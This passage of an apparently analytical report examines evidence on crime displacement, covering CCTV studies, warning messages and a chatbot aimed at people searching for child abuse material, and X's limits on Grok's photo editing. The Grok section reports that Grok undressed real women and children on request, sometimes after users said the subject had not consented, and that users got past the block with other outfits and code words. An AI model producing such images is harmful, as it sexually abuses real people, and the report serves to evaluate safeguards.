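Alexandrie suggests two explanations for the conflict with earlier car park studies. The Washington cameras may have failed because nobody was monitoring them and sending patrols, or the earlier studies may have overstated the benefit because of regression to the mean and other measures introduced at the same time. The Hawkeye results support the first explanation. Its operators gave the police about 14 pieces of evidence a month, and the share of offenses the police solved rose from 9% to 27%. But the second could also be right, because most of the earlier car park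 schemes came with lighting, fencing or guards. A randomized trial of monitored cameras in car parks would help settle the question, but Alexandrie's seven studies don't include one.

Alexandrie offers several explanations for the better results in streets and subway stations, and some fit the evidence better than others. One is that older studies underestimated the cameras' effect because whatever had driven crime up was still at work. If that were the usual error, studies with stronger designs should generally find larger benefits. But he cites an analysis of public surveillance studies in which those with stronger designs tended to find smaller benefits.

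He also notes that his studies come from Sweden and the Americas rather than Britain and involve newer cameras. Neither difference explains why crime in Stockholm's subway fell at central stations but not at suburban ones. Priks suggests that guards and police officers were closer at hand in the center. Quick response could also explain the fall in crime in Montevideo, where officers watched the cameras continuously and patrols arrived in about five minutes. But it can't be essential, since property crime fell in San Francisco without live monitoring. Most likely, cameras can deter some theft by themselves and deter more when someone is ready to respond.

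### Where the crime went

A well-designed study can still mislead if it counts crime only where the cameras are. *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’* describes a university campus experiment that used signs instead of cameras. The signs showed a pair of staring eyes and a message that thieves were being watched. Bicycle thefts at the places with signs fell from 39 in a year to 15, but thefts on the rest of the campus rose by almost the same number. Counting only the thefts at the signs would have shown a 62% reduction, even though the campus total barely changed.

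Displacement can also be partial. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2017), in *Do Security Investments Displace Crime?*, found that hiring a guard made an Italian bank 35 to 40% less likely to be robbed, but more than half of the deterred robberies moved to nearby banks without guards. Gill and Spriggs saw signs of displacement in three of the English schemes. Overall crime moved into the surrounding area in one, burglary did in another, and vehicle crime shifted into the gaps between cameras in the third. A count of the whole target area would have hidden that last shift.

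Most camera studies that look for displacement find little. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the 2019 review found limited displacement and some diffusion of benefit. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places and likewise concluded that these measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas.

This is encouraging, but displacement is easy to miss. Weisburd and Green (1995) argue in *Measuring immediate spatial displacement* that ordinary evaluations are poorly suited to detecting it, partly because researchers design them to measure the main effect. Suppose cameras cut nearby crimes from 200 to 150 a year, and all 50 move into a surrounding district that normally has 2,000. If crimes occur independently, the fall near the cameras is nearly three times the typical random change from one year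 to the next. The surrounding district's 2.5% rise is smaller than its typical random change. The study would report a significant benefit and no significant displacement, even though total crime had not changed.

*Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime* (Munyo and Rossi, 2020) found that crime in Montevideo fell by about 20% in monitored areas relative to places outside the city, with no evidence of displacement. Montevideo had seemed to be the clearest case of full displacement by cameras, but Alexandrie took that result from the paper's 2016 draft, *Is it displacement?*, which counted crime across the whole city and found that increases elsewhere canceled the entire gain. Given the published findings, the claim that Montevideo's cameras only moved crime around should be dropped.

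Munyo and Rossi reached the new result, according to their 2018 draft, by comparing unmonitored districts of Montevideo with districts outside the city, which they assumed the cameras couldn't affect. Thefts and robberies fell by 18% in the unmonitored districts, where they should have risen if crime had moved. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, which summarizes the published study, gives the same figure. Munyo and Rossi interpret the drop as diffusion of benefit.

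That interpretation is hard to accept. The draft's estimates imply roughly 470 fewer thefts and robberies a month across the unmonitored districts, but only about 70 to 120 fewer on the 277 monitored stretches of street. It would be odd for cameras to prevent at least four times as much crime in unmonitored districts as on the streets they covered. A citywide change is a more likely cause. In those years Uruguay's government hired more police, raised their pay, improved their equipment and brought in foreign criminologists to train them. Munyo and Rossi reply that their method removes such effects, but that works only if the reforms helped the rest of the country as much as the capital. If Montevideo gained more, the effect of the reforms would look like a benefit of the cameras and could also hide some displacement.

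The evidence that crime fell on the monitored streets is stronger. Crime there dropped by 19% relative to streets still waiting for cameras, and the two groups had followed similar trends over the six months before installation. The police also stepped up patrols in the same areas, so the drop isn't the effect of cameras alone. Its size also depends on the comparison group, and was 30% relative to all the other streets in the city.

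### Putting a number on displacement

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in an adjacent area with the change in the target area. Both counts are first divided by the count in a comparison area, to allow for the general trend:

quotient = (change in adjacent ÷ comparison) / (change in target ÷ comparison)

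Suppose crime falls from 200 to 140 in the target area and rises from 100 to 130 in the adjacent area, while the comparison area stays at 400. The adjacent area goes from 100/400 to 130/400, a change of +0.075. The target area goes from 200/400 to 140/400, a change of −0.15. Dividing the first change by the second gives −0.5, which means that half of the 60 crimes the cameras kept out of the target area moved to the adjacent one.

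A quotient of −1 means displacement cancels the whole gain, and below −1 the two areas together are worse off. A quotient above zero indicates diffusion of benefit. These readings apply only if crime fell in the target area, because otherwise the cameras had no crime to displace.

The answer depends heavily on the comparison area. If crime there had risen from 400 to 440, we would have expected crime in the target and adjacent areas to rise by 10% too, to 220 and 110. The cameras would then have kept 80 crimes out of the target area, with only 20 extra in the adjacent area, and the quotient would be −0.25. The answer also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries. *The effect of target, catchment, and comparison site operationalization on CCTV impact* tested several sets of boundaries for one neighborhood in Malmö, Sweden, and got different results, especially for property crime. Most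 of those results weren't statistically significant, so some of the variation may have been chance.

The quotient also has no confidence interval, so we can't tell how much of the apparent displacement might be due to chance. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler, 2018) replaces it with a sum. The change in the target area and the change next door are added together, after subtracting from each the change in a matched comparison area. In the first example, if the comparison areas stay level at 200 and 100 crimes, the total is −60 + 30, or 30 fewer crimes.

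If crimes occur independently, the variance of that total is the sum of all eight counts, 1,170, so its standard deviation is about 34. The 95% interval runs from 97 fewer crimes to 37 more. Because this interval includes zero, these figures can't establish that the cameras reduced crime at all once the adjacent area is included, despite the apparent precision of the −0.5 quotient.

The places where misuse could move are much harder to identify for an AI safeguard than for a camera. A company that checks only its closest competitor would miss people who switch to a model running on their own computer, so counting victims across all tools would be a safer measure.

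### Eleven years in Newark

Most camera studies are also too short to show whether an effect lasts. *Police-Monitored Closed-Circuit Television (CCTV) Cameras in Newark, New Jersey*, an entry on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programs, describes two early evaluations of a large police camera program that began in 2008. Both looked at roughly a year before and after installation. One compared camera sites with randomly placed comparison sites and found no significant effect on car theft. The other used comparison sites with similar earlier crime, arrests and neighborhood characteristics, and found a significant fall in car theft. Neither found a significant effect on thefts from cars, and CrimeSolutions rates the program "Ineffective".

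Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025), in *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?*, followed the program for 11 years. They compared the camera areas with a weighted mixture of places without cameras, chosen to resemble the camera areas before installation. Car theft fell in the first two years, but the fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time). The fall was significant in years three and four but later faded.

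Piza and colleagues call this a "sleeper effect" and suggest that the cameras needed time to deter thieves. That is possible, perhaps because thieves had to learn that someone was watching. But a drop in the p-value from 0.08 to below 0.05 doesn't show that the effect grew, since the same reduction can produce a lower p-value when the data are less noisy. Showing growth would require directly comparing the size of the effect in the two periods.

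The follow-up also found weak evidence of displacement, with robbery moving to nearby areas in the first two years (p = 0.09) and thefts from cars in years nine to eleven (p = 0.06). If the researchers tested three kinds of crime over three periods, both at the cameras and nearby, one or two of the 18 results would be expected to fall below 0.10 by chance alone. Still, a one-year study could not have detected the later displacement, even if it was real, and would have missed both the clearest reduction in car theft and the disappearance of that reduction.

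Some measures work for longer. *Can deterrence persist?* followed a randomized street lighting experiment for three years and found that crime stayed lower, without an eventual increase in arrests.

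## Warnings and a chatbot for people searching for child abuse images

Researchers can seldom randomize where street cameras go, because cities choose the locations. Warnings on a website are much easier to randomize, since software can decide for each visitor whether to show one. Criminologists have used this to test warnings aimed at people who look for child sexual abuse material (sexual images and videos of children). They couldn't offer real material, so they built decoy websites, or "honeypots", that look genuine but exist only to record what visitors do.

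### Decoy websites

Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, placed a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography among the real ones on a fitness website for young Australian men. This genre, which emphasizes how young the performers look, stood in for abuse material. The researchers randomly assigned the 419 visitors who clicked on the advertisement to five groups. The 100 controls went straight to the pornography site's landing page. The others first saw a warning about harm to viewers (74 people), harm to victims (65), the ability of police to trace visitors (81) or the possibility that the material was illegal (99).

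In the control group, 73% of people tried to enter the site, compared with 48% to 62% in the groups that saw a warning. The warnings about tracing and the law worked best.

In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues reused the fitness site with an advertisement that promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The new warning was that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One group saw only the text, and another also saw a short cartoon of a man being arrested after uploading a picture.

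| Group | People | Tried to enter the site |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 60% |
| Text warning | 177 | 43% |
| Text warning with cartoon | 249 | 38% |

The text warning reduced attempts to enter by 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 29. The further 5-point reduction with the cartoon could easily be due to chance.

Because the experiments assigned warnings at random, the warnings probably caused most or all of the difference. It's less clear how much of the effect came from the message itself, because warned visitors also had to click past an extra page. Even a blank page might have put some of them off, but neither experiment tested one. The first experiment gives a rough limit on the effect of the interruption. The share of people who turned back was 11 percentage points higher with its least effective warning than with no warning, and 25 points higher with its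 most effective. If the interruption alone had the same effect in every warned group, it probably explains less than half of the best result, although the groups are too small to be sure.

The bigger problem is that these visitors clicked on an advertisement for something that looked legal, whereas someone who types a search for abuse material has already decided to look for it and may be harder to deter. The experiments also recorded only one decision on one site, and a man who turned back could have found similar pornography elsewhere.

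CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective" based on the decoy experiments. This rating isn't comparable to its "Ineffective" rating for Newark's cameras, which was based on recorded crime, because the experiments counted clicks rather than crimes.

A third experiment, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), randomly assigned 474 people to a deterrent warning, one of two messages offering help, or no message. The offers of help were about as effective as the deterrent warning at dissuading people from continuing.

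### reThink on Pornhub

In February 2021 the pornography site Pornhub began showing a warning to people in the UK whose searches included terms linked to child abuse material. On March 11, 2022, it added a chatbot called reThink, which told them that the material was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the British child protection charity the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), a University of Tasmania study, examined data from July 2021 to August 2023.

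reThink was a simple scripted system. Its developers wrote the replies in advance, and it didn't use generative AI. About 80% of the people who engaged with it pressed buttons instead of typing. When Scanlan and colleagues read a sample of the typed conversations, they judged that the chatbot had handled about half of them badly.

The share of Pornhub searches that triggered a warning fell significantly over the period, and the evaluators think reThink was at least partly responsible. Their most useful evidence comes from July 2023, when the chatbot was off for about a month but the warning stayed on.

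| Period | Chatbot | Searches triggering a warning, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Not yet introduced | 101 |
| July 2022 | On | 80 |
| July 2023 | Off | 88 |

With the chatbot on, the rate was 20% lower than in July 2021 but only 8% lower than in July 2023, so the estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison year. Neither comparison is ideal, because two years of other changes separate the two Julys and Pornhub had rewritten the warning in May and June 2023. After the chatbot returned in August, the rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate before reThink was introduced. This counts against the claim that the chatbot reduced searches, though August provided less than a month of data.

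The evaluation had no comparison group, such as Pornhub users in a country without the warning, and no data from before the warning began, although the evaluators had originally proposed to include some. They therefore couldn't tell whether the warning reduced searches or whether such searches were declining anyway. Some users may also have learned which words triggered the warning and switched to others. The count covers only terms on the list kept by Aylo, Pornhub's owner, so it would fall even if those users kept searching for the same material.

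### What the 82% means

Between May 2022 and April 2023, almost 2.2 million sessions triggered at least one warning, and about 82% of them triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues call these single-warning sessions the "desist group". News coverage of the trial included WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*.

The 82% doesn't show that millions of people stopped. A session was the activity that a cookie recorded in one browser, sometimes over weeks, so a man who used both a phone and a laptop would count at least twice. More importantly, nobody knows how many sessions would have included only one such search without a warning. Some of the terms on Aylo's list were vague, and a person who typed one by accident or out of curiosity might never have repeated it. If 75% of the sessions would have had only one search anyway, the warning changed the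 outcome in 7% of them.

Scanlan and colleagues also found that when a session had only one warning, the warning tended to appear early, and they suggest that it deterred later searches. But a session with only one warning can't include a later search that triggered another, so the timing would look the same if the warning had no effect. Sessions with two to seven warnings are more informative, because a smaller share of searches triggered a warning in the last quarter of the session than in the first. That decline was small, and people may have given up on finding the material on Pornhub.

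### Who took the help, and who looked elsewhere

Few people used the help offered. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, less than one visit for every 5,000 appearances. The helpline identified 68 calls and online chats, from 46 people, that the intervention had probably prompted. The true number may be higher, since callers didn't have to say what had led them there. Some callers wanted help to change their behavior, while others just wanted to get rid of the warning. Chatbot use peaked at 10 p.m., but the helpline closed at 9 p.m. or earlier.

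Even a few dozen people getting help could justify an inexpensive chatbot if some of them stopped offending. The evaluation didn't measure whether any did.

Pornhub already checked uploads against known abuse images and had moderators review videos before publication, so someone who ignored the warning would probably have found little abuse material there. The warning can therefore prevent harm mainly by stopping people from looking on other sites, but Pornhub's data can't show whether they looked elsewhere. Many people whose first action was one of these searches stayed on Pornhub and watched legal videos, which suggests that they didn't all leave immediately for another source, though they could have gone to one later.

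*Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports interviews with offenders, most of whom said they had never seen an online warning. Those who had seen one ignored it. This is weak evidence that warnings fail, because the study included only people who had offended and so left out anyone whom a warning had stopped in time.

### Warnings on search engines

Google and Microsoft introduced warnings in 2013, along with filters that removed abuse material from their search results. *Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) found that searches for such material then fell by 67% in a year, while searches for adult pornography held steady. Searches for abuse material did not fall on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not taken similar steps. They did not rise there either, which suggests that people weren't moving to Yandex from Google, though Steel couldn't rule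 out a shift to file-sharing networks or the dark web.

This is stronger evidence than the Pornhub trend because it includes a comparison group and a check for displacement. But it can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the filters. The fall also began in July 2013, when the British prime minister publicly demanded action, before the companies announced the new warnings in November. Publicity may have deterred some people before they saw a warning.

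In February 2025, Google replaced a warning that mostly told people how to report abuse material with one that emphasized the consequences of seeking it and offered confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that got the new warning with five where Google showed no such warning before or after the change. It measured how often people who had searched for abuse material did so again in the same session. That share fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the comparison countries (interval 2.6 to 5.0). This is the added effect of the new warning over the old one, so it doesn't show how well either works compared with no warning.

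The study has a sounder counterfactual than the reThink evaluation, but it had only about three weeks of data from before the change. Google keeps detailed search data for 90 days, and the researchers didn't choose comparison countries until April, when the older records were no longer available. News events also affected the results. In March, the arrest of a former Danish politician probably led many people in the comparison group to make a single related search out of interest in the case. In the data, they looked like people who had searched for abuse material and then stopped, which temporarily hid the new warning's effect.

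Umbach and colleagues also couldn't see what people did after leaving Google, so they couldn't tell someone who gave up from someone who opened Tor, the anonymous browser used to reach the dark web. Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on one of the offers of help. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, recommend introducing future warnings through randomized trials. AI developers could introduce their own safeguards the same way.

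*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized test on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web. On seven days in the fall of 2025, Ahmia randomly showed one of nine messages whenever someone used a banned search term. People clicked a link to help after about 12% of the displays of a neutral message and roughly 20% of the displays of a message about the harm that searching and viewing do to children. In the first decoy experiment, warnings about harm had been less effective than legal ones at turning people back. The best message may therefore depend on whether the aim is to make people leave or to get them into treatment.

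The new messages didn't detectably reduce searching. When Ahmia introduced them, the odds that a search contained a banned term fell by an estimated 8%, but the interval ran from a 25% fall to a 13% rise. The estimate comes from a comparison over time, not from the random assignment, because Ahmia doesn't track individuals and couldn't see who searched again. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that earlier measures had already deterred many searchers, leaving fewer for the new messages to affect. That may be part of the explanation, but there were still many searches to prevent, since about 16% of all searches during the study triggered a warning.

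*More than 70 million warnings sent to people* (Carroll, 2026) lists ChatGPT among the services that now show similar warnings, alongside TikTok, Google and Meta's products. The 70 million warnings went out over two years. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Project Intercept Impact Report* (2026) credits the program with having "diverted hundreds of thousands of people away from offending" and toward its support services.

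A person who reaches a support page hasn't necessarily stopped offending. On Ahmia, the share of warnings that led to a click on help rose from 9% to 16% after the redesign, but searches did not clearly change. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that most platforms with such warnings have not publicly evaluated them, citing Protect Children's *Online Warning Messages for CSAM Prevention* (2025). The Google and Ahmia results come from search engines and may not apply to ChatGPT, where a user who sees a warning can keep arguing or rephrase the request in the same conversation.

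## Limits on Grok's editing of photographs of real people

The studies of Google's warnings had flaws, but each counted the same kind of search before and after the change. The main estimates for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, measure different things. X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, after users flooded it with requests to undress women and children in photographs. By one estimate, 65% of the images Grok posted before the restriction were sexualized. By another, about 3% of its image conversations in February and March produced intimate pictures of people who probably hadn't consented. The gap between these figures is therefore not evidence that X removed nearly all of the harm.

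Grok has a public account on X. A user could reply to a photograph of a woman and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) contrasts this single reply with the older way of making such pictures, in which a user had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere.

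The editing feature launched on December 29, 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. On December 31, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million from then to January 8, a fourteenfold increase. Because the launch and the post were so close together, we can't tell from these totals which contributed more to the increase.

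### What X changed

On January 8, or January 9 by some accounts, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly, but they don't give a figure. Paying users could still ask Grok to undress someone.

X announced stricter limits on January 14. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok's X account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also stop generating such pictures wherever they are illegal. X promised to remove posts that showed nudity without the subject's consent or the sexual abuse of children. An X spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* had already said that the company permanently suspends accounts over illegal content and treats asking Grok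 for such content the same as uploading it.

In the following week, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could go on making sexual images in private.

### How much was sexualized before the limits

The 65% comes from *Grok Floods X with Sexualized Images of Women and Children* (2026), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8, and used AI to help sort the sample. Its results table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized. The same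 share of all 4.6 million would be about 3 million images.

With a sample this large, sampling error could move the 65% by less than one percentage point. Sampling error matters more for the images of children, because the Center found only 101 of them. That count scales up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, which treats the central estimate as a minimum.

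The Center's definition of a sexualized image matters more than its sampling. It counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The definition did not consider consent, so it would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini or a similar edit a woman made of her own photograph. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of all sexualized images, of which an unknown share were non-consensual.

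Conger and colleagues made their own estimate for nearly the same days, using one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to detect sexual content, then checking a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualized images of women, a deliberately conservative figure. If someone had used the Center's method before an ineffective safeguard was introduced and the newspaper's method afterward, the share of sexualized images would have appeared to fall by more than a third.

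### How much was non-consensual afterward

Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, 2026, by checking Grok's page of replies at random times each day. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the pictures were still retrievable for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have explicitly requested an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable pictures. Without that review, the published share would have been 5.3%.

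The researchers couldn't ask the people in the pictures whether they had consented, so they judged consent from the wording of the requests. In 57 cases, the user claimed to be the person shown. Excluding those cases gives 2.94%, the lower end of the published range. The range therefore reflects uncertainty about consent rather than sampling error.

The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures could matter, because X or the users may have deleted the worst ones. But even if each had contained a non-consensual intimate image, the share would still be below 6%. Disagreement about what the pictures show is harder to resolve. When three of the researchers judged the same 200 conversations, their agreement was substantial but not complete. They differed over whether some pictures were intimate and whether some showed a real person.

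| Estimate | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29–January 8 | Anyone in a sexual pose, revealing clothing or sexual fluid | 65% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19–March 27 | A user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person, and Grok made it | 2.94–3.05% of conversations with an image |

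### Why 65% minus 3% means nothing

The main problem in comparing the two studies is in the third column. A picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit counts as sexualized under the Center's rule but isn't a case under Fontana and colleagues' definition, so some of the gap would exist even if X had changed nothing. The Center also counted images, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations, but this difference probably matters less. Their conversations averaged about three posts, typically an earlier post, the request and Grok's reply, so one conversation is close to one request.

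The abusive share of Grok's images can also change when the amount of harm does not. Fontana and colleagues looked only at conversations in which Grok made an image, so their figures exclude refused requests. Suppose Grok gets 1,000 requests, half of them abusive, and refuses 480 of the abusive ones. The remaining 20 are 3.8% of the 520 images it makes. If Grok then starts refusing half of the harmless requests too, the same 20 images become 7.4% of the total, and the safeguard looks worse although it protects as many people as before. The paywall, by contrast, cut the number of images and probably the number of victims, whatever happened to the share.

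The fad might have ended without any restrictions. Grok made about 490,000 images a day between December 31 and January 8, compared with about 35,000 a day in the nine days before. If users had lost interest and use had returned to the earlier level, the number of images would have fallen by 93%. Use might have settled higher than that, because the editing feature was new. Still, X acted at the height of a craze, so some decline was likely whatever it did. News coverage and the threat of prosecution may also have put people off.

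The non-consensual share probably fell by the spring, though the two estimates support this only weakly. If the share had already been as low as 3% in early January, only about one in 21 of the Center's sexualized images could have been a non-consensual picture of a real person. That is hard to believe, because the craze consisted largely of strangers undressing women in the women's own photographs. These figures can't show how much the share fell or how much X's measures contributed.

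### What got through

It is much clearer that the block failed in some cases. X had announced that Grok's account would not put real people in revealing clothing, but the account was still doing so publicly five to ten weeks later. Cases appeared throughout the study, usually in a few percent of each day's image conversations and once in slightly more than 6%. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok produced sexualized images even when users told it that the subject had not consented.

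One reason may be that users switched from bikinis to costumes that the block missed, which would be displacement to another method within the same tool. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases in Fontana and colleagues involved a change into swimwear, the example X had used when it announced the block. More than half involved some other sexualized outfit, such as a bunny suit or latex, and 60% asked for more skin or cleavage. Lefkowitz's audit of 43 earlier incidents, which Fontana and colleagues summarize, also found that users substituted code words to get past safeguards. But nobody can measure any switch in outfits from the spring data alone, because there is no matching breakdown for early January.

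The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active were responsible for 309 cases, a fifth of the total. Suspending those nine would have taken little effort, though its effect would have depended on whether they opened new accounts.

X's promise to remove illegal posts is easier to check than its block on new ones. Of the 101 sexualized images of children in the Center's sample, 29 were still public on January 15, according to Holyrood. The other 72 were gone, but users may have deleted some of them, and every image had already had at least a week to circulate. An earlier audit by Qiwei and colleagues, also summarized by Fontana and colleagues, did have a comparison group. The researchers reported some images to X as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of those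 reported as non-consensual nudity.

### Comparisons that X made possible

X introduced its limits in stages, which could have served as natural experiments. For five or six days in January, free users had lost the feature while paying users kept it with no new limit on what they could request. The change in paying users' output over those days could have shown how fast the craze was fading. If free users had been making 100,000 sexualized images a day and paying users' output fell by 30%, the paywall would probably have prevented about 70,000 images a day rather than 100,000, because free users would have made fewer even without it.

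This comparison covers only a short period, and people who pay for X may be keener on Grok than those who don't. Some free users probably subscribed to carry on, which would make the craze seem to last longer than it did. X could correct for that by excluding anyone who subscribed after the paywall went up.

Comparing countries can't show whether the block on Grok's X account worked, because it applied everywhere at once. The same method can test the separate block on generating images where they are illegal, which, like Google's new warning, applied in some countries but not others. Indonesia and Malaysia also announced blocks on Grok altogether, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. A researcher could compare reports of new sexual deepfakes to police and helplines in those two countries with reports in neighboring countries. The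 results would need careful interpretation, because governments are most likely to block a tool where public alarm is greatest, and alarm alone can increase reporting.

None of the three estimates above used these comparisons. The Center and the newspaper ended their counts when the paywall began. Fontana and colleagues started theirs five weeks after the January 14 announcement, and they say they can't tell from their data whether the abuse became more or less common.

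### Where users could have gone

The nearest alternatives were Grok's own website and separate app. The website still produced graphic non-consensual images for free after the paywall went up, according to Futurism. The app reportedly still undressed real people in images after January 14, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes. Users also had dedicated "nudify" apps and forums that share sexual deepfakes. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X*, for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that the problem on X goes much further than Grok.

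This evidence shows that users could go elsewhere, but not whether they did. Even if every one of them had moved to Grok's website, the limits might still have reduced harm. A picture made in private reaches nobody else until the user posts it, and some users won't bother. On X, part of the abuse was posting the picture under the victim's own photograph, where friends and strangers could see it. After such a move, a count of images made would show complete displacement, while a count of images that other people saw would show a benefit. An evaluation would need both counts and the number of people depicted.

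### What regulators have found, and what the logs could settle

On January 26, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle wrote about it. By then, X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. None of them assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

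Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its own case on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, reports no finding yet on whether X broke the law. Ofcom discovered that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X. The company fixed this problem, which was not directly connected to the Grok reports. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to illegal content and plans another update before the end of the year. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, Ofcom decided in February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case.

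Ofcom staff also tested Grok on X with their own accounts in February and March, as Ofcom's *Transparency notice* explains. Fontana and colleagues studied almost the same weeks, so the two sets of results would be a useful check on each other. The October update doesn't include Ofcom's test results.

Even a final ruling may not show whether the limits worked. Ofcom describes its job as judging whether services "have taken appropriate steps" to protect people. A company can take appropriate steps that achieve little, and it can still break the law even if its measures reduce harm.

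X could answer much of the question from its own records. It could draw a random sample of images from every week between December and March and have the same reviewers judge them all by one definition, without knowing which week each image came from, so that the standard stayed constant. Its logs should also include refused requests, deleted posts and the number of people who saw each picture. Combined with xAI's records from the Grok app and website, they could show whether a user whom Grok refused on X tried again on the app or website an hour later, but not whether the user tried another company's tool.

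Outsiders have had little chance to do this work. In late 2025, X rejected a data request that Fontana and colleagues made under a Digital Services Act provision for researchers who study systemic risks. They then gathered their sample through ten accounts they created for the purpose, probably in breach of X's rules. AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its research too. Regulators have more power, and Ofcom has already used its powers to obtain what it calls an extensive amount of information. But X is required to keep its internal records on Grok only until "at least the end of this year", according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). Unless someone extends that requirement, the data needed for a proper comparison could start to disappear in January 2027.

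## The closure of MrDeepfakes and a new federal law

The evidence on Grok can't show whether users it refused made the same pictures elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for this kind of displacement after MrDeepfakes closed. The site was one of the best known for deepfake pornography, which consists of fake sexual images and videos of real people, made without their consent.

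MrDeepfakes shut down on May 5, 2025. A notice on its homepage gave lost data and the withdrawal of a "critical service provider" as the reasons, according to Michigan Public's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, on April 28, but nobody has confirmed that the bill caused the closure. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, but platforms had another year to prepare for the removal rule.

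Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the closure as a single event, and conclude that deepfake activity moved to other sites instead of declining. They have good evidence that activity grew on two other sites, but much weaker evidence that it moved there from MrDeepfakes.

### How synthetic control works

The study covers the anonymous message board 4chan and two large pornography sites, which the researchers call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. All three sort posts into subforums or categories, a few for deepfakes or similar content and dozens for other pornography. The researchers counted new posts in each subforum or category every week from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote.

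The synthetic control method compares the deepfake subforum with a weighted average of several other subforums, because no single one is likely to have followed the same path before the vote. A computer calculates weights that are never negative and add up to 100%, so that the average follows the deepfake subforum as closely as possible before the vote. The researchers then keep the same weights for the weeks afterward. The estimated effect is the gap between the deepfake subforum and the weighted average in those weeks.

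Suppose a site has two other subforums, and giving each a weight of 50% produces a perfect match:

| Week | Deepfake posts | Subforum X | Subforum Y | Half X, half Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First before | 100 | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| Second before | 115 | 100 | 130 | 115 |
| Third before | 110 | 70 | 150 | 110 |
| After | 160 | 90 | 150 | 120 |

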